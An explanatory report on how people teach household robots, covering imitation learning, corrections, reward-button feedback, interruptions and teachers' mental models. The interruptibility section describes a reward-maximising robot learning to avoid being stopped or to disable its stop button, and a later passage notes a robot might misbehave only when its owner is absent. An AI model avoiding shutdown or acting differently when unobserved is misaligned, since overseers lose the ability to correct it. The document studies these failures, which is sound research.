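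| What the robot has learned | Blue box on the right | Red cup on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Leave boxes | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Leave red things | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Do not reach left | Takes it | Takes it |

If the robot takes both objects, the owner still can't be sure it has learned "do not reach left", because "leave red boxes" leads to the same behaviour. She would need a red box on the right to tell the two rules apart. She can only test for rules she has thought of, and the robot may be using one that would never occur to her. She can also use the same objects to teach the robot, because once she has demonstrated leaving the blue box and clearing the red cup, none of the wrong rules fits everything she has shown.

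de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem with a car. A network learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly and fails on the road, because the light only comes on after somebody has braked. An identical network drives well if the dashboard is masked. Extra information made the imitation worse.

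Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver would not expose the error, because the light and the brake occur together in those too. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a realistic driving simulation in which one program could see the car's recent path and another could not. The program with the history predicted the driver's actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.49 against 3.38. So when a robot accurately reproduces its owner's demonstrations, that gives her little evidence about which rule it follows.

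A robot with a memory is especially prone to this. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that repeat their previous action, because consecutive actions are very similar in most demonstrations.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network in which they could switch each of n input factors on or off, giving one policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They then asked the expert about the situations in which these policies disagreed most, or ran the policies and compared their rewards. Asking the expert this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. An owner can't switch off her robot's inputs, but she can rearrange the objects on the table before it starts. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses such changes to identify misleading inputs without further questions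 to the expert, though it was tested on two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses the direction of the teacher's gaze during the demonstration, which shows what she considered important.

Large training sets have not removed the problem. General-purpose robots now often run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The collection combines recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks, so a policy can infer the likely task from the background and ignore the instruction.

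Xing and colleagues express the strength of such a link, for two sets of recordings with nothing in common, as

I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the sets, measured in bits, counting both what matters for the task and what doesn't. If each set contains one object filmed from one viewpoint, C is 0 and I is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the object completely. With two equally common objects and two equally common viewpoints in each set, C is 4 and I falls to 0.5.

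They also tested this on a real arm by training the VLA model π0 on one object seen from camera A and another seen from camera B, then swapping the cameras. The model's actions mostly depended on the camera rather than the instruction, and its success rate was only 0.2. When they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, the success rate on the swapped combinations rose to 0.75 and the shortcut disappeared, although the new demonstrations did not include those combinations. The household robot's owner could do the same by demonstrating a third object, such as a bowl, on both sides of the table. That would weaken the link between side and action, but the blue box and red cup are more directly relevant to the rule she cares about.

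Variety alone does not help, however. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulated training set from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. An owner who moves the medicine box every day but always puts the same tray under it may teach the robot to avoid trays. In a similar example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

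### Corrections and practice in present-day robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combine corrections with the robot's own practice in a method called RECAP. They work at the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, and their robot was a pair of arms running a VLA model. After learning from demonstrations, the robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. The program then trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. It uses these estimates to work out the advantage of each action:

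advantage = reward over the next N steps + value at the end of them − value at the start

Every step reduces the reward by 1, so an action has a positive advantage if it brought success closer than the value function predicted. The program labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the policy on all the attempts, good and bad, with these labels. When the robot goes back to work, the program sets the label to "positive" to prompt the policy for the better kind of action.

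The program labels every human correction "positive", whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense if the teacher always corrects well. If the household robot's owner panicked and knocked the arm away from the medicine box, a program like RECAP would treat the blow as an example to follow.

Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

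Little of this measures the value of corrections. The collar test used no corrections, and neither did a two-round experiment with T-shirts and shorts in which output per hour rose by 50%. In an experiment on assembling cardboard boxes, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included corrections. Output fell after one round and doubled after two, but no comparison shows what the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful mainly for large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not find alone. Taking over disrupts the robot's movement, even experts do it inconsistently, and it does little to improve qualities such as speed. They note that this is "in contrast to theory", meaning the analysis behind DAgger.

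*PathTime-VLA* (2026) separates the training stages more clearly. Training on demonstrations and DAgger-style corrections gave 57 successes in 60 attempts over three tasks. Further training on the outcomes of attempts raised this to 58, but mainly made the robot faster. The corrections helped most with inserting a part, which requires precise contact and recovery from near misses, although it was not the longest task. An owner with little time might therefore save her corrections for the point where the robot usually fails. In *CARE* (2026), training on corrective movements raised π0's average success rate on four two-armed tasks from 30.8% to 50.0%, with 100 trials per task, but its success rate at stacking two cubes was still 14%.

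Some corrections don't change the robot's network. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a person watches a robot fail and describes the error in one sentence, which a language model turns into a small, timed adjustment to the robot's movements. The adjustment can correct a constant offset. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, it raised the arm's success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30. It can't supply a skill that the robot lacks, and success on two long tasks stayed at 0 in 30.

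The same study reports that the correction rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts in simulation, in conditions like those of training. Such figures need to be compared with the results of simply trying again. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran a VLA policy three times from each of a set of starting points without any intervention, and the outcomes differed for 39–60% of the starting points. Some of the 65 attempts might therefore have succeeded on a second try without the correction. The result with the moved base is more convincing because it compares success with and without the correction.

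Physical Intelligence's later robots need less teaching, or a different kind. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on demonstrations, failures and data from robots that had practised, all labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. They warn that without such labels the model would average different strategies and perform poorly, much as Fukushima and Tani suspect happened to Torobo. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company reports that π0.7 matches the separate RECAP models at laundry, espresso and box assembly without extra training for each task.

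A person can also talk π0.7 through a new task one step at a time, and the program can then use the recorded instructions to train a higher-level policy that gives the instructions itself. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded at an air fryer task 5% of the time without step-by-step guidance and 95% of the time while someone was coaching it. It is uncertain how new the task was, because The Decoder found a training video of another robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside.

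RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model and repeats. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this leaves time to test the robot between updates. A newer method, described in Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), trains while the robot practises. The large model stays fixed, and a small network learns to adjust the movements it produces, with hundreds of updates a second and optional human corrections. The robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of data within a two-hour session. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for a person operating the robot remotely and 228 for the original model. With this method, a correction could change the owner's own robot the same evening, but she would have no pause between updates to check the result.

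Other projects leave out the teacher's corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that, after initial training on the task, pool their attempts and improve a policy from success or failure alone. This saves the owner work, but it makes the definition of success more important. If an attempt counts as a success whenever the cups reach the sink, a robot that pushes the medicine box aside to reach them will score as well as one that leaves the box in place.

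## Teaching by reward and punishment, and stopping the robot

Unlike guiding or correcting the arm, evaluative feedback doesn't show the robot a movement, so the teacher need not be able to do the task well herself. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each used such feedback to train a program to play a bowling video game. After 15 minutes of training, every program at least matched its trainer's average score.

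SAIL had "good" and "bad" buttons, and the household robot might have them too. The effect of a press depends on how the learning program uses it, which the designer decided before the owner bought the robot.

### One press, three meanings

Suppose the robot usually picks up the medicine box, but today it only nudges it. The owner presses "good" because a nudge is an improvement, although she would rather the robot didn't touch the box at all.

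A standard reinforcement learning program treats the press as a reward, a quantity to collect as much of as possible. It tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under this reading, nudging the box has earned something, and so has every movement that brought the robot to the box. The robot now has a reason to go back and nudge it again.

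Knox and Stone designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009 to read a press as a judgement of the action just taken. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains, TAMER assumes that the trainer has a function H(s, a) in mind, which gives −1, 0 or +1 to action a in situation s. The program learns an estimate Ĥ of this function from her presses and then picks the action with the highest estimate:

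π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER doesn't add up future presses, so the robot has no reason to return to the box for more praise. But the robot now rates nudging as a good action in that situation. If the owner later presses "bad" for a nudge, that press contradicts her earlier one.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) compares the action with the robot's habits. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model the trainer's feedback as an advantage:

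A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose grabbing the box is worth 0, nudging it 5 and leaving it alone 10. While the robot nearly always grabs the box, V is about 0, so a nudge has an advantage of about +5. Once it nearly always leaves the box alone, V is about 10, so a nudge has an advantage of about −5. The owner can therefore praise a nudge early on and punish it later without contradicting herself. She can also stop praising the robot for leaving the box alone once it always does so, because that action then has an advantage of zero.

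COACH puts her feedback f directly into the rule that changes the policy:

Δw = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here w stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the change. Changing w in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. A positive f makes the action more likely, a negative f makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Many reinforcement learning programs have a critic, which estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that in COACH the human replaces the critic.

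| How the program reads the press | What "good" means after a nudge | What the robot does next | Effect of a later "bad" for nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to accumulate | Nudging earned something | Looks for chances to nudge again | Reduces what it expects to earn by nudging |
| Judgement of the action (TAMER) | Nudging is right in this situation | Nudges until another action has a higher estimate | Conflicts with the earlier press |
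| Judgement relative to habit (COACH) | Nudging is better than what it usually does | Nudges more often | Makes nudging less likely, without a conflict |

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. In its first two attempts, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same passable detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of that detour an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

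Participants therefore praised or blamed the same step depending on what the dog had done before. However, the praise was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had told participants in advance how good their dog was, which may have encouraged them to make the comparison.

### Feedback on a moving robot

A physical robot keeps moving while its trainer reacts. People typically press a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are responding to. MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made six to 24 more decisions before the press. Their program applied each press to the decision six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to those before it. For an ordinary press, a decision one second further back received about a fifth of the full weight. A special +4 reward kept almost its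 full weight over that second, so the trainer could use it to reinforce a long sequence of actions.

With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave the +4 reward. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

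In one constructed case, praise made TAMER forget a lesson. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large number. He then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, and he rewarded it with a single press. It then drove forward, because the single press was smaller than the earlier total and so lowered the estimate for staying still. An owner whose praise becomes less enthusiastic over the weeks could undo her own lesson in the same way.

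These trials show that COACH can work on a physical robot, but not how well it would work for an ordinary owner. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the styles of feedback that suit COACH. The researchers built the image features by hand around the colours of the two objects, and they reported no success rates. The word "convergent" also needs qualifying. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage, the kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for that kind of feedback and two others.

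### How people use the button

All three readings assume a press refers to something the robot has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, checked this with a video game, Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen trainers taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by fetching ingredients, mixing them and putting the tray in the oven. Sophie learned by Q-learning, which treats feedback as reward. The trainers could send a message with any value from −1 to 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The researchers told them that the messages were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

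Many people still used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf in front of her, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used. The program could not recognise a hint, so it credited the reward to whatever she had just done. If the household robot's owner says "good" as the gripper turns towards a cup, meaning "yes, that one", a program like this may reinforce the turn rather than the choice of cup.

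The trainers also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average). Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or gave up on negative feedback because she didn't visibly react to it. Generous early praise makes many useless actions look worthwhile to a program that accumulates reward.

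Contrary to what Thomaz and colleagues expected, people gave more feedback per action as the session went on, apparently because they noticed it was working. Other studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, which is one of the patterns COACH was built to exploit. The difference may depend on how visibly the learner improves. Sophie seemed to learn in jumps, so her trainers had to wait to see that their feedback mattered. Seventeen of the 18 trainers eventually taught her the task, which shows that people can succeed with a program that misinterprets part of what they mean. However, these trainers had above-average experience of machine learning, and the kitchen was far simpler than a real one.

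### When praise pays better than finishing

Praise can also teach a robot not to finish. Suppose the owner gives the household robot 1 for approaching a cup, 0 for moving back and 3 for clearing it, and the robot accumulates reward with a discount of 0.9. If it approaches the cup and clears it, it earns

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

If it approaches, backs away and approaches again for ever, it earns 1 at every second step:

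1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

So the robot loops, and the owner sees it dithering in front of the cup, although it is doing what her rewards favour. If she subtracts 1 each time it moves back, the loop is worth only (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.53, and the robot clears the cup. A penalty of about a third would be just enough. With the original rewards, looping is worth more than clearing the cup only if the discount γ, which the designer sets and the owner probably never sees, is above about 0.85.

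In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues used reward loops to find out what people mean by a reward. A loop is a series of steps that a reward-maximising learner could repeat for ever to collect more reward. A trainer who wants to supply an incentive should avoid loops, whereas one who wants to signal "that step was correct" may create them without noticing. Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Of 39 people who judged isolated steps, 36 created at least one loop. To decide whether a mixture of treats and scoldings was worth collecting, Ho and colleagues used each participant's own opinion of what a dog would prefer.

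Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. An owner who praises the robot whenever its gripper is near a cup would be doing the same.

Ho and colleagues found that trainers did not reduce their rewards for intermediate steps when a dog was exploiting them. In their experiment, 180 people trained dogs that really learned. Some dogs maximised reward, and others treated each reward as evidence about what the trainer wanted. All of them learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated rewards as evidence consistently learned to go into the house.

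The obstacle for the reward-maximising dogs was the way human trainers rewarded them, not the difficulty of the task. Simulated trainers successfully taught every type of dog by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden.

Another group trained a dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. They did reduce their praise, but they were still rewarding the intermediate steps after seven days of perfect behaviour. People seem to expect punishment to work as a signal too. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues report that people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to be as effective as harmful ones.

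A designer who still wants the program to accumulate reward can prevent loops in general with potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell set out in 1999. The program gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher closer to the goal. For a move from s to the next situation s′, the extra reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 1 beside the cup and 0 both away from it and after clearing it, approaching earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and retreating earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second step is discounted by 0.9, so a round trip is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, however often the robot repeats it. Clearing the cup earns the original reward of 3 minus the potential of 1, which is 2. Approaching the cup and then clearing it is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7, the same as if the owner gave 3 for clearing the cup and nothing along the way.

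This holds for longer sequences too, because each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next. From a given starting point, the extra rewards add the same total to every course of action, so they can speed up learning without changing which course is best. The owner can't calculate these rewards in her head while the arm is moving, so the program has to do it.

Rewarding only the finish also removes the loop. Physical Intelligence's RECAP has a similar effect on real robot arms, because every step earns a reward of -1 and circling a cup only lowers the robot's total. RECAP also calculates the advantage of each action, which the trainer has to supply by hand in COACH. The trainer no longer has to make split-second judgements, but the robot needs far more practice. The shirt-collar test took 1,200 attempts, whereas the TurtleBot needed less than two minutes per behaviour, although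 folding a shirt is much harder than driving towards a ball.

### Why stopping the robot teaches it something

Stopping a robot can act as feedback even if its owner doesn't think of it that way. If the robot was about to earn a reward, the stop takes it away, and a program that learns from rewards will connect the loss with the situation in which it happened. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor job more important.

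They also give a small numerical example. A robot with a discount factor of 0.5 can choose a job that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, or one that gives 1 but passes through a place where the operator may stop it. Without interruptions, the higher-reward job is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the other 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator stops the robot there at least half the time, the higher-reward job is worth less than 1.75. A robot that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore take the job where nobody stops it. With more options, it might learn to disable the stop button, or to press it if being stopped brought more reward.

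Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, and not as an event in its surroundings. Their interruptible policy is

INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here h is the robot's history so far, π is its ordinary policy, and π_INT is the policy, such as "stop moving", that it follows when interrupted. I(h) is the designer's rule for when an interruption should start, for example after a button press, and θ limits the probability that the interruption then starts. The robot should act as if nobody would ever stop it again, so the ordinary policy is called safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it eventually chooses actions as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

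Q-learning already has this property. After an action a in situation s, it updates its estimate by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 3, the forced stop is worth 0 and γ is 0.9. Q-learning passes back 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 even if the owner has just stopped the robot. Sarsa passes back 2.7 if she leaves it alone and 0 if she stops it, so her interruptions lower the estimated value of the previous step. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa's update use a next action drawn from the robot's ordinary policy, even while the robot carries out the forced one.

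### What safe interruptibility leaves open

The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the robot can get from any one to any other, and that it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A household robot that breaks a glass cannot return to the situation in which the glass was whole. SAIL's value system used Q-learning, but this does not make SAIL safely interruptible, because its camera images did not form a small table of situations that it could revisit endlessly. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent in any deterministic computable environment, but nobody could build that agent. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. COACH adjusts its policy directly, so the proof does not cover it.

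If an interruption always succeeded in some situation, the robot might never explore what comes after it, so θ has to stay below 1 during learning and only approach it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has visited the situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore one press in ten after 100 visits, about as often as SAIL failed to obey "freeze". A smaller constant makes failures rarer but can't eliminate them, so there is good reason to keep the emergency stop outside the learning program.

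How the owner physically interrupts the robot also matters. The mathematics applies if pressing the button makes the robot carry out its own stopping policy. If she instead grabs the arm or lifts the robot off the table, she changes what happens in the world after the robot's action, and a robot using Q-learning will learn from that change as it would from any other. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions for later work. A robot that shuts down at two every morning should prepare for the shutdown rather than act as if nobody will stop it.

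The most important assumption for a teacher is that the reward function is already correct. If it is, the robot has nothing to learn from being stopped and is right to ignore the stop. But an owner who stops the gripper on its way to the medicine box usually does so because the robot has learned the wrong thing. If the robot's program is safely interruptible and she does nothing else to correct it, the robot will reach for the box again.

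Luo and colleagues take the opposite approach in a method called RLIF, which uses interventions as a training signal. If a program counts each intervention as a penalty of 1, for instance, it becomes less likely to repeat the movements that led to one. The owner's own movement need not be a good example, as it must be in RECAP, because the program learns from the fact that she stepped in.

A penalty for interventions brings back the problem that Orseau and Armstrong tried to remove. The robot can avoid the penalty by leaving the medicine box alone, but also by reaching for the box only when the owner is out of the room. If she is always there during lessons, both habits fit what it has experienced. Separate controls for stopping and punishing would at least let her choose which stops the robot learns from. She could halt it because the doorbell had rung without teaching it to avoid the table,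 and add a "bad" press when it was heading for the box.

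## Judging what the robot has understood and choosing the next lesson

The household robot's owner presses "bad" as the gripper nears the medicine box, and the gripper draws back. She may have taught the robot something, or only interrupted one movement. Her choice of the next lesson depends on which she believes, and that depends on her mental model of what the robot knows and how it learns. People tend to base this model on their experience of teaching other people, who react during a lesson and usually remember some of it afterwards. A robot's reaction, or lack of one, may not show whether it will remember the lesson.

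### When a lesson changes the robot

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classifies robots by how closely their learning follows the teaching, which it calls coupling. The scale has four main positions. With no coupling, the robot takes part in the lesson but nothing it has stored changes. With singular coupling, it updates once, after the teacher finishes a full set of demonstrations. With iterative coupling, it updates several times in a session, for example after each part of a task. With step coupling, it updates continuously while the teacher is teaching. Hybrid robots combine these. One might adjust its grip continuously but revise its map only at the end of the day.

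Dallas and colleagues did not classify the robots in this table, but their definitions suggest these positions.

| Robot | When its stored skill changes | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| NEO, in a session at home | When 1X later retrains the model for the whole fleet | None during the session |
| Arms trained with RECAP | After each batch of attempts | Singular, repeated for each batch |
| Torobo | After each of ten lessons | Iterative |
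| SAIL, in the corridor | While the trainer walks it along | Step |

A teacher can judge a lesson by the robot's next attempt only if the robot's model changes before that attempt. SAIL's did, so if it repeated a mistake straight after a correction, the correction had not been enough. NEO's model does not change that quickly, so its owner cannot judge her lesson by a mistake repeated the same evening.

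Dallas and colleagues apply the scale twice to each robot, once to its actual updates and once to what the teacher could notice. They assume that a teacher first recognises learning when the robot's behaviour visibly changes. A robot that updates constantly may therefore seem to learn nothing for a while and then improve suddenly.

A preliminary test of the scale used 20 studies in which a person influenced a learning robot, selected from the 195 references of a survey on interactive robot learning. Some of these robots only appeared to learn. Their scripted gaze and movements led people to exaggerate their actions and change their timing, although this could not improve the robots' later behaviour. Dallas and colleagues call this an illusion of learning.

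None of the 20 studies had a robot with pure step coupling. Three hybrid systems learned continuously during the task, with the teacher's feedback arriving at selected moments, so the result doesn't rule out continuous learning. SAIL, which was outside the sample, seems to have learned continuously more than two decades ago. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. For example, Dallas and colleagues discuss RLIF among the systems with no coupling, although it trains on the teacher's interventions.

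### Teaching a robot that looks attentive

One of the 20 studies shows how strongly people respond to a robot that isn't learning. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, asked 59 adults with almost no experience of robots to teach a humanoid eight everyday actions, such as wiping a window or hanging up a telephone. After each demonstration the robot repeated the action, either copying the object's whole path or moving the object straight to its final position. Tutors could demonstrate an action again as often as they liked, but the robot always used the same kind of copying for that action.

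Tutors demonstrated an action 2.64 times on average when the robot went straight to the final position, and 1.56 times when it copied the path. For actions such as wiping, where the movement matters more than the sponge's final position, they averaged 2.99 demonstrations when the robot went straight there. Repeating the demonstration was a sensible response to an apparent misunderstanding, but it could not have corrected the robot.

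The robot's gaze affected how people demonstrated an action even the first time, before the robot had tried to copy it. When its gaze followed the object, people took 8.98 seconds on average and moved the object at 0.24 metres per second, compared with 6.74 seconds and 0.32 metres per second when it stared at a fixed point.

A third group taught a robot that looked at the object, its start and end positions and the tutor in random order, with timings modelled on infants. Their demonstrations took 8.89 seconds, almost the same as those of the people whose movements the robot was following. Slower demonstrations may be easier to learn from, so a robot that looks attentive could improve its owner's teaching. But the owner's impression that the robot is paying attention is poor evidence that it is. In some trials the robot looked ahead to where the object would end up, as if it had guessed the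 goal, but the researchers had programmed that position in advance.

A false impression of when a robot learns can also be useful. Dallas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, although it learned only after the session. People who taught this robot considered varied demonstrations more important than did people whose robot stayed still, and their data led to better performance.

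### Measuring the mismatch

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to measure the gap between what a teacher means to teach and what the robot learns. Their virtual robot had to fill a three-by-three grid with tokens so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column. In each lesson, the teacher showed it three tokens and typed her intention in at most ten words. The robot saw only the tokens. It learned "blue" from three blue tokens and "unique shapes" from three tokens of different shapes.

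A language model then matched her sentence to a list of concepts, and a program calculated the mismatch for the lesson:

S = 1 − (learned concepts that she intended) / (all concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, S was 1. A teacher who announced "large tokens" but showed three small ones also scored 1, because the robot learned "small" instead. She received feedback based on her average score over all lessons so far.

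The formula penalises unintended learning but not failure to learn what the teacher intended. In one of Richter and colleagues' examples, the teacher wants to teach unique shapes and unique colours, and the robot learns only the colours. They give the mismatch as 0.5, but the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would produce their answer. If the household robot's owner meant to teach "clear cups" and "leave boxes" and the robot learned only the first, the published formula would give a mismatch of 0, the score for a perfect lesson.

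Richter and colleagues divided 150 people into three groups of 50, each with up to 25 lessons. People who received feedback based on the mismatch score taught 80.9% of the concepts on average. Those whose feedback showed only whether the robot had learned something taught 73.4%, and those without feedback taught 68.3%. The mismatch-score group's advantage over the no-feedback group is fairly secure (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the group with simpler feedback was barely significant in a one-sided test (t = 1.66), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

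Teachers in the mismatch group did not feel that they understood the robot better. They averaged 2.06 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. The feedback may have steered them away from bad lessons without explaining why they were bad. It also required a complete list of what the robot had learned, which an owner who can't inspect the robot's internals doesn't have.

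### Judging the robot over several weeks

A teacher's judgment of what the robot knows can also become outdated, because a later lesson may damage an earlier skill. Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, had 60 students each teach 25 household objects to a Fetch robot, which has a camera and one arm. Each student taught five objects in each of five sessions, which were about six days apart on average. For each object, the student put it on the table, typed a name and saved about five pictures of it. The student then asked for objects by name, and the robot pointed to them.

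Each student had a robot with one of three learning methods. The table gives the approximate share of requests that the robot answered correctly.

| Learning method | Session 1 | Session 2 | Sessions 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on the newest objects | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Keep a separate summary of each object | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Retrain on all the pictures so far | 60% | 60% | 45% |

When the robot forgot objects, students' ratings of its trustworthiness, competence and usability fell over the sessions, so they noticed the problem. Their tests were not a neutral measure of it, because each student chose which objects to ask for. In the later sessions, many students with the forgetful robot asked for more new objects than old ones. For those students, the forgetful robot scored about as well as the robot that kept separate summaries.

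Suppose a robot recognises 80% of the objects it was taught today and 10% of those it was taught earlier. If its owner tests four new objects and one old one, she can expect a success rate of (4 × 0.8 + 0.1) / 5 = 66%. If she tests the same robot on one new object and four old ones, the expected rate falls to (0.8 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 24%. After a lesson about cups, she therefore also needs to check whether the robot still recognises the medicine box, even though the lesson didn't involve it.

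The names the teacher chooses also affect the result. Some students used the name "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a black mug in three different sessions. Each new object refreshed the old name, so the forgetful robot did better with these students.

### What the robot's signals reveal

Hesitation can indicate uncertainty if the designer has made the robot pause when it is uncertain. Vollmer and colleagues describe a simulated learner by Thomaz and colleagues that looked at every object involved in the actions it was considering. The more options it had, the longer it paused, which gave the teacher time to point out the right object. If the household robot worked like this and paused while looking between a cup and the medicine box, its owner could tell that the box was still an option. In another robot, the same pause might come from slow computation or from a gate like SAIL's that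 holds back a movement. Quick movement doesn't prove understanding either, since a robot that has firmly learned the wrong rule would also move without pausing.

**Gaze** can show where the robot expects something to happen. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, used it to preview the robot's understanding during a demonstration. When the teacher picked up an object, the robot predicted which bin she would put it in and looked at that bin. It turned its head at the speed

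v = v_max × p

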